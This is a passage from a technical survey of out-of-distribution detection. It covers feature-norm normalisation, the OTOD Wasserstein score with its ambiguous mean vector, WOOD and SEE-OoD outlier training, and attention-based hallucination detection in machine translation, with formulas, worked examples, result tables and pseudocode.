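Both kinds of division discard the vector's overall size, usually called the feature norm. After either one, f and 10f are identical, so they are the same distance from any reference. Whether this matters depends on what the feature norm indicates about an input.

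### What the feature norm can reveal

There is a good reason to expect larger norms for familiar inputs. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, write each logit, leaving out the bias, as

ℓ_c = ‖f‖ ‖W_c‖ cos θ_c

where W_c is the weight vector of class c and θ_c is its angle to f. A longer f widens the gaps between logits. With two classes, weight vectors of length 1 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, a norm of 5 gives a top probability of 0.88, and a norm of 10 gives 0.98. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, so it also pushes up the norms of training images.

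Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a related argument about the sum of absolute activations, or L1 norm. They construct a hidden classifier by replacing the weights from a layer to the logits with +1 or −1, according to their sign. If the active channels are exactly those with a +1 for the correct class, that class's hidden logit adds up all the activity and so equals the norm. OOD inputs that get low confidence from this hidden classifier then also have small norms. For non-negative features, dividing by the sum removes this norm.

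The theorem depends on those conditions, and training affects how well they hold. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random binary labels. The norm then separated OOD images from the training images, but not from new CIFAR-10 images. When every image had the same label, the norm could not separate OOD images even from the training images.

The norm has a mixed record as a detector. Yu and colleagues found that the last block of a ResNet-18, which produces f, also responded strongly to OOD images, so the norms of in-distribution and OOD images overlapped. The block before it separated them better. They chose the block without OOD data, by shuffling training images as 3 × 3 jigsaw puzzles and picking the block whose norm this reduced most. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the chosen block's norm had an average FPR95 of 13.5%, compared with 28.7% for energy. But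 on the ResNet-18 it did worse than energy on Places365 (62.5% compared with 43.7%), and it was not effective on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The good results also come mostly from a layer that a penultimate-feature score does not use, so they probably overstate what such a score loses by normalising.

Later results conflict even on the direction of the effect. Hassan and colleagues found that, in well-trained models, ID images had larger activation statistics in most channels. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that natural OOD images often had larger norms than ID images in ImageNet models, while noise images tended to have smaller ones. A rule that rejects images with small norms would therefore catch the noise but miss many natural OOD images.

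Training can be designed to strengthen the signal. In *GEODE* (2026), the norms of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images overlapped after ordinary training of a ResNet-18, with a gap of 0.32. The paper's own training method widened the gap to 1.04. *BootOOD* (2025) also treats the norm as a measure of confidence, and trains an extra part of the network to give smaller norms to mixtures of classes. A post-hoc score cannot use either method, because both change training.

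### When removing the norm helps

Müller and Hein give the most extensive evidence for dividing the feature vector by its length. They computed the Mahalanobis score on 44 pretrained ImageNet models, with and without this step. Normalising lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 models. On NINCO, a test set whose makers removed images of ImageNet classes, the average FPR95 fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

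Müller and Hein's explanation is that the Gaussian model behind the score, with its one shared covariance matrix, fits the features poorly. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian have nearly equal lengths, but the lengths of feature vectors in a SwinV2-B transformer varied widely, both between and within classes. As a result, the score varied with length. The detector rejected every OOD feature vector when Müller and Hein doubled its length and accepted every one when they halved it. It even accepted the zero vector, which resembles no class. This can happen because the average squared Mahalanobis distance from a training feature to its own class mean always equals the number of dimensions, 1,024 for this model. The acceptance threshold is therefore high, and the origin can fall within it.

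This also explains some odd failures on easy inputs, because plain-coloured and other simple synthetic images often produce small norms. A score fails on a kind of image if it accepts at least 10% of those images as in-distribution. Of 17 kinds of simple images, the unnormalised score failed on 10 with the SwinV2 model and 14 with a CLIP-based one. The normalised score failed on none with either model.

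The three exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. The transformers were trained with augreg, a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Their norms already varied little, so there was nothing to correct, and FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on one and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the other.

A feature vector can be partly normalised by dividing it by ‖f‖^α instead of ‖f‖. The result has length ‖f‖^(1−α), so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 gives unit length. The vectors f and 2f from the example are 5 apart at α = 0, 0.93 apart at α = 0.5, and identical at α = 1. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested this on 12 ImageNet transformers. The best exponent varied widely with the model and the OOD set, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in norm. They chose the exponent for each model using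 only ID data, based on the local dimension of the features and how quickly within-class variance falls off across directions.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the same formula to output-based scores and makes the strongest case for keeping the norm. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over OOD sets.

| Score and test | Original features | Partly normalised | Unit length | Source |
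| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, 44 ImageNet models | 42.5 | not tested | 34.9 | Müller and Hein |
| Mahalanobis, 8 CIFAR-100 models | 52.5 | not tested | 44.1 | Müller and Hein |
| Mahalanobis, 12 ImageNet transformers | 37.2 | 35.3 | 36.0 | Janiak and colleagues |
| MSP, CIFAR-10 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 27.8 | *Exploiting Local Flatness* |
| MSP, ImageNet-200 | 43.2 | 40.6 | 40.4 | *Exploiting Local Flatness* |
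| Energy, ImageNet-200 | 45.0 | 44.8 | 88.0 | *Exploiting Local Flatness* |

The last row shows a large effect. Full normalisation also cut the energy score's AUROC from 87.5% to 64.9% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. The paper's explanation is that normalisation discards informative differences in magnitude. But MSP, computed from the same normalised features, improved slightly.

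The formulas may explain the difference. Shrinking f to length 1 makes the logits small, and for small logits log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c) is close to log C plus the average logit. With 200 classes, the largest logit then has almost no influence on energy. MSP still depends on how far the largest logit is above the others, so it mostly ranks inputs as before. If this is right, the collapse reflects a weakness of energy more than a general problem with normalised features.

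KNN also ignores the norm, and it reached an AUROC of 88.5% on ImageNet-200, slightly above energy with the norm intact. So a distance-based score can work well there without the norm.

None of these experiments measured a W1 score, and the gains for Mahalanobis come largely from a better-fitting covariance matrix, which W1 doesn't use. For a W1 detector, unit length is a reasonable default under the point reading, but worth testing against α = 0 and a few values in between on the same network.

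## Computing the score against a mean vector and a zero vector

OTOD compares three of a classifier's vectors (features, logits and softmax probabilities) with two references, a mean vector and a vector of zeros. Gao and colleagues give the formula but don't specify how a vector becomes a distribution or what is averaged to produce the mean vector. Both choices affect which inputs the detector flags. The closed forms and worked numbers below follow from the definition of W1 and are not taken from the OTOD paper.

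### The procedure

For each test image, the detector does the following:

1. Divide the feature vector f by its Euclidean length to get f̂.
2. Compute W1 from f̂ to u, which Gao and colleagues call "a mean vector", and from f̂ to o, the zero vector. Keep the smaller distance and reverse its sign:

   S(f̂) = −min[W1(f̂, u), W1(f̂, o)]

3. Divide the logits by their Euclidean length and score them in the same way.
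4. Divide the original logits by a temperature T, apply the softmax, divide the result by its length and score that too.
5. Average the three scores.

The formula allows any non-negative weights that sum to one, but Gao and colleagues set all three to 1/3 throughout. For both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28, they use T = 10 for CIFAR-10 and T = 3 for CIFAR-100. They borrowed the temperature from an earlier detector, ODIN, and give no rule for choosing it.

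A high S means ID. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* that this is the usual convention in the field. Because of the minimum, a vector gets a high score if it lies close to either reference. Gao and colleagues describe this as an ensemble effect.

It isn't obvious why a familiar image should lie close to a vector of zeros. The distance depends on how the method converts f̂ into a distribution.

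### What the distance to zero measures

If the coordinates are amounts of mass in bins, the zero vector has no mass, so W1(f̂, o) is undefined. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a standard Python function for W1 on a line, likewise requires weights with a positive sum.

If we treat the whole vector as a single point, every input is at distance 1 from the origin, because every f̂ has length 1. The zero vector then provides no information about the input and only stops S from falling below −1.

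If the coordinates are d values on a line, each with mass 1/d, the zero vector is d values at 0. All of its mass sits at one place, so W1 is the average distance to that place:

W1(f̂, o) = (1/d) Σ_i |f̂_i| = ‖f‖₁ / (d ‖f‖₂)

Here ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations and ‖f‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The ratio measures how evenly the activation is spread across channels. If k of the d channels are equally active and the rest are off, the ratio is √k/d. With 512 channels, it ranges from 0.002 when one channel is active to 0.044 when all are equally active. For f = (1, 2, 2, 4), the ratio is 9/(4 × 5) = 0.45, and for a vector with four equal positive entries it is 0.5.

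Since S is the negative of this distance, the zero-vector term gives high scores to concentrated vectors and low scores to evenly spread ones. It does not depend on the signs of the values.

This reading is an inference, because Gao and colleagues don't state it. It is the only one of the three in which the zero vector distinguishes between inputs. It is also what a programmer gets by default, because SciPy treats two plain lists as equally weighted values on a line. (The point reading would need a different function, SciPy's *wasserstein_distance_nd*.) However, the proof of OTOD's theorem bounds W1 by total variation, which fits the mass reading better, though that proof leaves out the zero vector.

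The softmax part gives another reason to doubt the point reading. Suppose u has the same positive number c in each of its K places. The squared distance from a normalised softmax vector p̂ to u is then 1 + Kc² − 2c‖p̂‖₁, which gets smaller as p̂ gets more even. For every positive c, a completely undecided prediction would therefore be closer to u than a certain one and would get a higher score, so the softmax part would tend to work against detection.

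Heng Gao's *Publications* page lists the paper under ICASSP 2025. The paper links to code in the HengGao12/OTOD repository, and anyone reproducing the method should take the reading of f̂ and the value of u from that code. The rest of this section uses the line reading.

### The softmax and logit parts

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so the distance to zero simplifies further:

W1(p̂, o) = 1 / (K ‖p‖₂) = 1 / (K √(Σ_c p_c²))

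The zero-vector term therefore ranks inputs by Σp², the sum of squared probabilities. That sum is 1 when all the probability is on one class and 1/K when it is spread evenly over K classes, so confident predictions get high scores.

The zero-vector term ranks inputs in the same order as GEN with γ = 1 and all classes included, because GEN's formula is then −Σp(1 − p) = Σp² − 1. MSP also gives this order when there are two classes, but it can give a different one when there are more. For example, probabilities of (0.60, 0.40, 0) have a lower maximum than (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) but a higher sum of squares, 0.52 against 0.46. The zero-vector term therefore ranks the first prediction, which is split between two classes, above the second, which has a slightly higher maximum but spreads out its remaining probability.

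The logit part behaves less like an established score. The distance to zero uses absolute values, so a strongly negative logit counts as activity. Dividing by the vector's length also removes the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. For the two made-up images from the beginning, with logits (11, 4, 3) and (7, 0, −1), the energy score ranks the first as more familiar. Their distances to zero are 0.497 and 0.377, so the zero-vector term ranks the second as more familiar.

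The three parts also vary on different scales. With 512 features, the feature part's distance to zero can change by at most 0.042. The other two can each change by up to 0.216 with ten classes, about five times as much, and by up to 0.09 with 100 classes. Equal weights of 1/3 therefore don't give the three parts equal influence, and the balance shifts with the number of classes. Rescaling each part by its spread on ID data would fix this, but it would require stored statistics.

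### Why the temperature matters

A modern classifier gives most images a top probability near 1, so the softmax part of the score varies little between them. Suppose a ten-class network outputs one top logit and nine equal lower logits for each of two images, and the top logit is 8 above the others for image A and 12 above for image B. At T = 1, the top probabilities are 0.997 and 0.9999, and the distances to zero are 0.1003 and 0.1000. At T = 10, the top probabilities fall to 0.20 and 0.27, and the distances become 0.301 and 0.275. The difference between the distances is about 85 times larger at T = 10, so it can affect an average of three scores.

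Raising T much further removes the difference again. When T is large compared with the logits,

Σp² ≈ (1/K)(1 + V/T²)

where V is the variance of the logits across classes. The softmax part then ranks inputs by V, but the differences shrink in proportion to 1/T² and the other two parts drown them out. This fits what Gao and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100, where raising T helped detection at first and then harmed it, on both networks.

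### What the mean vector could be

"A mean vector" has at least three plausible meanings. Every entry could be the average of the input's coordinates, every entry could be a fixed number that is the same for all inputs, or the vector could be an average over training data. The table shows the first two for a normalised softmax vector whose probability is split equally among some of ten classes.

| Classes sharing the probability | S with the zero vector only | S with u = the vector's own mean | S with u = 1/10 everywhere |
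| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (certain) | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 2 | −0.141 | −0.141 | −0.141 |
| 5 | −0.224 | −0.224 | −0.224 |
| 8 | −0.283 | −0.113 | −0.223 |
| 10 (uniform) | −0.316 | 0 | −0.216 |

When u is the input's own mean, a uniform (completely undecided) prediction gets the best possible score, because all its coordinates equal that mean and the distance is zero. The certain prediction scores −0.1, so the two are in the wrong order. When u is 1/10 everywhere, the uniform prediction scores −0.216 and the order is right, although predictions split between five or eight classes score slightly below the uniform one.

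If the normalised vector is non-negative and every coordinate of u equals c, we can find the closer reference by capping the vector's coordinates at c and averaging them. If the average exceeds c/2, u is closer. Otherwise the zero vector is closer and u does not affect the score. Concentrated vectors have many coordinates near zero, which is why the top rows of the table agree.

At T = 1 most predictions are concentrated, so the choice of u would seldom matter for the softmax part. A high temperature flattens the predictions, though, and u can then decide the order. For images A and B at T = 10:

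- With u = 1/10 everywhere, the scores are −0.201 for A and −0.175 for B, so the more confident image ranks higher.
- With each vector's own mean, they are −0.059 and −0.093, and the order is reversed.
- With a uniform vector that has itself been scaled to length 1, u has the value 0.316 everywhere. The scores are −0.072 and −0.126, also reversed.

The last case is easy to produce by accident. If a programmer starts from the uniform distribution and normalises it like every other vector, each entry becomes 0.316 instead of 0.1, and the softmax part then ranks the less certain of the two images first.

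An average over training data has the same problem. If the classes are balanced and the network treats them alike, the average softmax vector is about 1/10 everywhere, which gives the right order here. Dividing each vector by its length before averaging gives larger entries. If the training images resembled A and B in equal numbers, the entries would be about 0.288, and the order would be reversed again. A training average would also fit poorly with the description of OTOD as using no ID data, though a user could compute it once in advance.

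The logit part has the same sensitivity. For logits of (11, 4, 3) and (7, 0, −1), the zero-vector term gave the first image a score of −0.497 and the second a higher score of −0.377. If u is each vector's own mean, the first image's score rises to −0.276 and the second's stays at −0.377, so the first image now scores higher.

Gao and colleagues probably did not use the vector's own mean, at least under the line reading. They found that adding the softmax part improved detection on CIFAR-100, which would be unlikely if that part tended to reward undecided predictions, as it does with the vector's own mean. A small constant such as 1/K fits their result better, but the formula alone isn't enough to confirm that they used one.

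### Does even activation mean an unfamiliar input?

A concentrated softmax vector represents a confident prediction, which is a clear reason to treat it as familiar. This reasoning doesn't carry over to feature vectors, and experimental results conflict on whether unfamiliar images spread their activation over more channels or fewer.

Some evidence supports OTOD's direction, such as Hassan and colleagues' observation that OOD images produce more uniform activations. The feature part of OTOD, used alone on CIFAR-100, had an AUROC of 74.5%, so its direction was right on that network, whatever u was. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports that, in a sparse latent representation, OOD images activated the core features of their assigned class, but more weakly than real members did. Weaker core features would make a vector flatter if everything else stayed the same, but the finding is about strength,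 and dividing by the vector's length removes overall strength.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. Their method, SCALE, computes the ratio

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above a chosen percentile)

A large r means the top channels hold a small share of the total, so the activation is spread out. In a network with 2,048 features, r was clearly larger for ImageNet images than for OOD images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. SCALE multiplies the features by exp(r) before computing the energy score, so images with evenly spread activation are scored as more in-distribution.

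Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an image's activations before the ReLU follow a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The ReLU then sets the negative activations to zero. If μ/σ is higher for ID images, more of their channels remain nonzero, and for a range of percentiles the top channels hold a smaller share of the total activation.

Under the same model, the distance to zero in a large layer approaches E[a]/√(d E[a²]), where a is an activation after the ReLU. This value always rises with μ/σ. With d = 2,048 features, it is about 0.0125 when μ/σ is 0 and 0.0095 when μ/σ is −0.5. If an ID image has the first value and an OOD image has the second, the ID image is farther from zero and gets the lower score. OTOD's zero-vector term would therefore rank ID and OOD features in the wrong order on networks that fit this model.

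Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested SCALE's ratio on more networks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, ID images again had the higher ratio, and SCALE raised the energy score's average AUROC from 83.7% to 90.2%. On vision transformers and other networks with negative activations, the original ratio failed because positive and negative values cancelled in the sums. Kim and colleagues replaced every activation with its absolute value, as the distance to zero already does. ID images then had more even activations than OOD images on a ViT-B/16, a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B. But the separation got worse on a DeiT3-B, and the ID and OOD ratios nearly coincided on a BEiTv2-B.

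The pattern seems different on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18, the type of network Gao and colleagues also used, scaling by the ratio lowered the average AUROC from 89.6% for plain energy to 86.2%. If ID images had clearly more even features there, scaling should have helped. This doesn't prove that the direction is reversed on CIFAR-10, because scaling could also have added noise. Still, carrying OTOD's feature part over from CIFAR to ImageNet without checking its direction would be risky.

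### Sparser states in language models

Language models are further evidence against a fixed direction. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the final-layer state of the last input token in Qwen and Llama models. They made tasks harder in four ways: more complex reasoning, more answer choices, contexts that contradict what the model has learned, and longer contexts. In all four, the average state became sparser, meaning that fewer coordinates carried most of the activity. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing a related sentence before the question with a random word raised the share of squared activation in the top 5% of coordinates from 57% to 76%.

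That share is the study's main measure, called Top-k Energy. It differs from the distance to zero because it squares the activations and ignores how the remainder is spread. The vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35) both have about 64% of their energy in the top quarter of their coordinates, but their distances to zero are 0.35 and 0.46.

Jin and colleagues also report Hoyer sparsity, which is directly comparable with OTOD. For a state h with d coordinates,

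Hoyer(h) = (√d − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1) = (√d − d · W1(ĥ, o)) / (√d − 1)

The second form follows from the formula for the distance to zero. As Hoyer sparsity rises, the distance to zero falls proportionally, so OTOD's zero-vector term rises. Hoyer sparsity rose with difficulty in these experiments, so the zero-vector term would on average have been higher for harder inputs, indicating that they were more familiar.

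A third measure in the study, the average absolute activation, is easy to confuse with the distance to zero. This average isn't divided by the vector's length, so it falls when the whole vector shrinks, even if the activation is spread as before.

A detector has to judge one input at a time, and sparsity is only weakly related to difficulty at that level. Across the five difficulty levels of a mathematics benchmark, the correlation between sparsity and difficulty was above 0.89 in magnitude. Across individual problems in a larger collection, the correlation between difficulty and the energy in the top 10% of coordinates was only 0.13 for a 3-billion-parameter model (about 2% of the variation) and 0.27 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (about 7%). In the smaller model's eighth layer, the correlation had the opposite sign. A hard problem also isn't necessarily OOD in the class-based sense used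 for image classifiers.

Jin and colleagues link the effect to training. They trained small transformers on artificial facts and tested them on memorised facts, new combinations and harder combinations. Only the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had steadily sparser states as the tests got harder, and the differences were small. The top 5% of its coordinates held 29.6% of the energy on memorised facts, 29.8% on new combinations and 30.1% on harder ones. On a fixed set of training examples, that share rose from about 27.5% to 31.8%, then fell to 27.8% as training continued. They suggest that a model first picks out a few useful features and later represents familiar inputs with many. If so, the evenness of a representation depends partly on how long the network has trained, and two checkpoints of the same network could need different thresholds.

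Anyone using the feature part should therefore check its direction on their own network, which requires some OOD examples. An untested alternative is to store the typical distance to zero for ID inputs and flag inputs whose distance is much larger or smaller. This would require storing only one number, but it would miss OOD inputs whose evenness is typical of ID inputs.

### Pseudocode

This version uses the line reading. The caller has to supply u for each part, because the published formula doesn't specify it. A vector of all zeros has no direction, so it needs separate handling before the division.

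```
function part_score(v, u):
    v = v / euclidean_length(v)
    to_zero = mean(abs(v))
    to_mean = mean(abs(sort(v) - sort(u)))
    return -min(to_mean, to_zero)

function otod_score(f, logits, T, u_f, u_logits, u_p):
    p = softmax(logits / T)      # T = 10 for CIFAR-10, 3 for CIFAR-100
    return ( part_score(f, u_f)
           + part_score(logits, u_logits)
           + part_score(p, u_p) ) / 3

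accept the input as ID if otod_score(...) >= threshold
```

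## Using labels, a uniform distribution or stored examples as the reference

OTOD's formula doesn't fully specify its mean vector, but other Wasserstein detectors have exactly defined references. WOOD measures how far a classifier's softmax output lies from the class labels. A detector of faulty machine translations compares attention weights with a uniform distribution, stored examples, or both. Softmax outputs and attention weights are already non-negative and sum to one, so, unlike feature vectors, they don't need to be converted into distributions. The worked numbers below follow from the published formulas.

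### The nearest label

A class label is a distribution with all its mass on one class, written e_k for class k. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *WOOD*, score an input by the smallest distance from its softmax output p to any label:

s = min_k W1(p, e_k)

A high score means the input is OOD. A label k puts all the reference mass on one class, so only one transport plan exists and the distance is Σ_i p_i d(i, k), where d(i, k) is the ground distance from class i to class k.

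The simplest transport cost is 0 for probability that stays on its label and 1 for probability that moves to another. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the distances to the three labels are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score, which is the smallest distance, is 0.3. Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) prove in *SEE-OoD* that with this cost the score always equals 1 − max p. Since max p is the MSP, a lower MSP always means a higher score, and the two methods rank inputs identically on any given network.

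Wang and colleagues also propose a "dynamic" cost, which depends on the prediction itself. Moving a unit of mass from class i to the label costs 1 − p_i, and mass that is already on the label's class pays this price too. The score becomes

s = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

For the same p, this is 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.46. The value is the same for every label, so the minimum over k is unnecessary. The dynamic cost isn't a distance because it can be nonzero between a point and itself, so the result isn't strictly a W1 distance either. It ranks inputs in the same order as the zero-vector term that Gao and colleagues apply to softmax outputs.

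Neither score accounts for how similar the classes are to each other, but a transport cost based on similarity would. Song and colleagues give the example of road signs, where "crosswalk ahead" is closer to "stop sign ahead" than to "highway". Suppose moving mass between the first two costs 0.2 and every other move costs 1. Then (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.14, while (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) scores 0.22 because more of its remaining mass is on the distant class. MSP gives both predictions the same score. However, the similarity-based cost could make near-OOD inputs harder to detect. An unknown kind of crossing sign might get (0.5, 0.5, 0), which scores 0.5 with the 0–1 cost but only 0.1 with this one. Neither group tested such a cost.

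Wang and colleagues recommend the dynamic cost when there are many classes because it is faster. Their Sinkhorn-based code took an average of 0.0307 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with the 0–1 cost and 0.0035 seconds with the dynamic cost, measured over 100 images. But when only one transport plan is possible, Sinkhorn's algorithm is unnecessary. The closed forms take one pass over the class probabilities with either cost, so speed is no reason to prefer one over the other.

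### What the training adds

With the 0–1 cost, WOOD can only beat MSP by changing the network. It therefore isn't a post-hoc method. Wang and colleagues train the classifier on labelled ID images and unlabelled outliers together, with the loss

L = (mean of −log p_y over ID images) − β (mean of s over outliers)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second rewards the network for giving outliers a high score, which moves their predictions away from every label. A uniform prediction gets the highest score, which is 1 − 1/K for K classes under either cost.

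Wang and colleagues chose β = 0.1 by searching from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and report that this value gave good detection without hurting classification. At that value the outlier term is small. With ten classes it can lower the loss by at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whereas an ID image with a correct-class probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 in the average that forms the first term. Each training batch held 50 ID images and 10 outliers.

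The outlier term also does little to correct outliers that the network already classifies with near certainty. With the 0–1 cost, the derivative of the score with respect to the largest logit is −p(1 − p), where p is the largest probability. This is −0.21 at p = 0.7 but only −0.001 at p = 0.999. WOOD trains on outliers from the start, before the network becomes so confident, which probably reduces the problem. The term could work less well when added to a classifier that is already trained.

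### Nearly perfect results on familiar outliers

Wang and colleagues tested WOOD on a DenseNet, another common convolutional network. They compared it with the Mahalanobis score and with ODIN, which applies a temperature to the softmax and slightly alters the input image. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| ID data | OOD data | ODIN | Mahalanobis | WOOD, 0–1 cost | WOOD, dynamic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
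| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 87.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 78.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 15.9 | 18.7 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 4.3 | 17.2 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 13.4 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.03 |

These results were striking for 2021, though the claim that WOOD improved both metrics in every case isn't quite right. On the resized images, ODIN had an AUROC of 99.1%, against 98.8% for WOOD with the 0–1 cost. How well the results measure WOOD's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on where the training outliers came from.

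The paper lists no outlier datasets other than those used in the tests. According to the instructions for Wang and colleagues' published code, the training command takes one ID dataset and one OOD dataset, such as CIFAR-10 and cropped Tiny ImageNet, and the program routinely tests the model during training. So the training and test outliers very probably came from the same source. If so, the SVHN result mostly measures how well a network can separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers after seeing both, which is close to ordinary supervised classification.

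Song and colleagues trained WOOD with outliers from the same source as the OOD test images and varied how many it got. Even with only four SVHN images for each of the ten digits, 40 in all, WOOD missed 4.2% of SVHN test images at the usual threshold, while ODIN missed 18.5%. With 4,096 images per digit, WOOD missed 0.4%. ODIN also had some information about the outliers, since Song and colleagues tuned its settings on a validation set that included OOD images, but tuning a couple of settings uses far less of that information than training the whole network does.

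### When one kind of outlier is missing

Song and colleagues then withheld some of the outliers from training. They trained classifiers on eight classes of FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and treated the other two, bags and ankle boots, as OOD. The training outliers included both classes in one version and only bags in the other, while the test used both each time. A second experiment did the same with house numbers, treating the digits 8 and 9 as OOD and using only 8s as training outliers. The table gives the percentage of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, with 4,096 training outliers per available class.

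| OOD classes | ODIN | WOOD, trained on both | WOOD, trained on one | SEE-OoD, trained on one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bags and ankle boots | 68.6 | 99.5 | 66.2 | 99.2 |
| Digits 8 and 9 | 70.4 | 98.1 | 88.1 | 100.0 |

On the clothing test, withholding the boots from training eliminated WOOD's advantage over ODIN. Adding more training bags barely helped, as WOOD detected 65.9% of the OOD images with 64 bags and 66.2% with 4,096. The test has 1,000 images of each OOD class, so if WOOD detected every bag, it detected only about a third of the boots. Boots may have been hard to detect because the ID classes include sneakers and sandals. On the digits, however, learning to reject 8s largely carried over to 9s.

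Song and colleagues propose SEE-OoD as a remedy. It keeps WOOD's 0–1 score and adds a generator, a second network that produces artificial images. Training rewards the generator for images with a high score, and rewards the classifier for lowering that score while raising the score of real outliers. This pushes the generator into regions that the real outliers don't cover. SEE-OoD needs some real outliers to start from. With only four training bags, it caught 48.3% of the OOD clothing images, slightly fewer than WOOD. With eight, it caught 71.3%, with an average deviation of 7.7 points across three runs.

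In these tests, the missing class still comes from the same dataset as the known outliers. In use, an unfamiliar input may resemble nothing in training. For this reason, *outlier exposure*, the general name for training on outliers, usually relies on a large and varied auxiliary dataset. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the web-text collection C4 as an example for language models and notes that it is hard to find outliers that fully represent those met in use. *W-DOE*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, raises the same problem and warns that auxiliary data can bias the detector. The most informative test of WOOD would use auxiliary outliers from an unrelated source, but its published results don't include one.

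### Distance from uniform attention

Machine translation systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that has little to do with the source sentence. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) use the system's cross-attention to look for hallucinations. For each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, the system gives the source tokens attention weights that sum to one. The researchers average these weights over the attention heads of the last decoder layer and over all the output tokens. The result, π, gives each source token's share of the total attention.

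Their first score, Wass-to-Unif, is the distance from π to the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the n source tokens a share of 1/n. With the 0–1 cost it is the total variation distance:

s = ½ Σ_i |π_i − 1/n|

For π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this is ½(0.367 + 0.133 + 0.233) = 0.37. A high score suggests a hallucination. The reasoning is that a system that ignores the source often puts most of its attention on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation or the end-of-sentence marker.

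A sharper peak therefore lowers the score when the references are labels but raises it when the reference is uniform. If (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) sharpens to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), WOOD's score falls from 0.3 to 0.02, while Wass-to-Unif rises from 0.37 to 0.65. A confident class prediction counts as familiar under WOOD, whereas concentrated attention counts as abnormal under Wass-to-Unif.

The score also depends on sentence length. If the system spreads its attention evenly over m of the n source tokens and gives none to the rest, the distance is 1 − m/n. With five attended tokens, the distance is 0.5 in a sentence of ten tokens and 0.9 in a sentence of fifty. Comparing translations of similar length would reduce this effect, but Wass-to-Unif doesn't do so.

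### Distance to stored examples

Guerreiro and colleagues' second score, Wass-to-Data, replaces the uniform distribution with attention patterns from good translations. They ran the system on held-out text and kept the 250,000 translations that an automatic quality measure, COMET, rated highest. To score a new translation, the detector

1. selects stored translations whose length is within 10% of the new one's, taking a random 1,000 if there are more;
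2. computes W1 from the new π to each stored pattern;
3. averages the four smallest distances.

A high score again suggests a hallucination. As in KNN, using only the nearest patterns avoids averaging over separate clusters. The ground metric here is distance along a line, so W1 is the area between the cumulative distributions. If the line is the order of the source tokens, W1 depends on where the attention goes as well as how concentrated it is.

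Suppose the store holds three patterns, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and the detector averages the two smallest distances. The pattern (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 away from them, so it scores 0.2. Its mirror image, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), is 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6 away, so it scores 0.75. Wass-to-Unif gives both patterns a score of 0.37.

Wass-Combo computes Wass-to-Unif first. If that score exceeds the 99.9th percentile of its values on held-out text, the detector uses it, rescaled to match Wass-to-Data. Otherwise, it computes Wass-to-Data. This saves time because the detector doesn't have to compare the most obvious cases with the stored examples.

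Guerreiro and colleagues tested the scores on 3,415 German–English translations in which people had marked the hallucinations. These occurred without artificial noise in the source text. Wass-to-Unif had an AUROC of 80.4%, Wass-to-Data 84.2% and Wass-Combo 87.2%. Wass-to-Unif did worse than the translation system's average log-probability, a simple baseline that needs no extra computation and reached 83.4%. At a threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations, Wass-Combo also flagged 47.6% of the other translations, compared with 59.0% for the log-probability. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages, flagged only 26.9%. Wass-Combo was the best detector that used only the system's internals, but it flags too many acceptable translations to run unattended.

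### Which faults each reference catches

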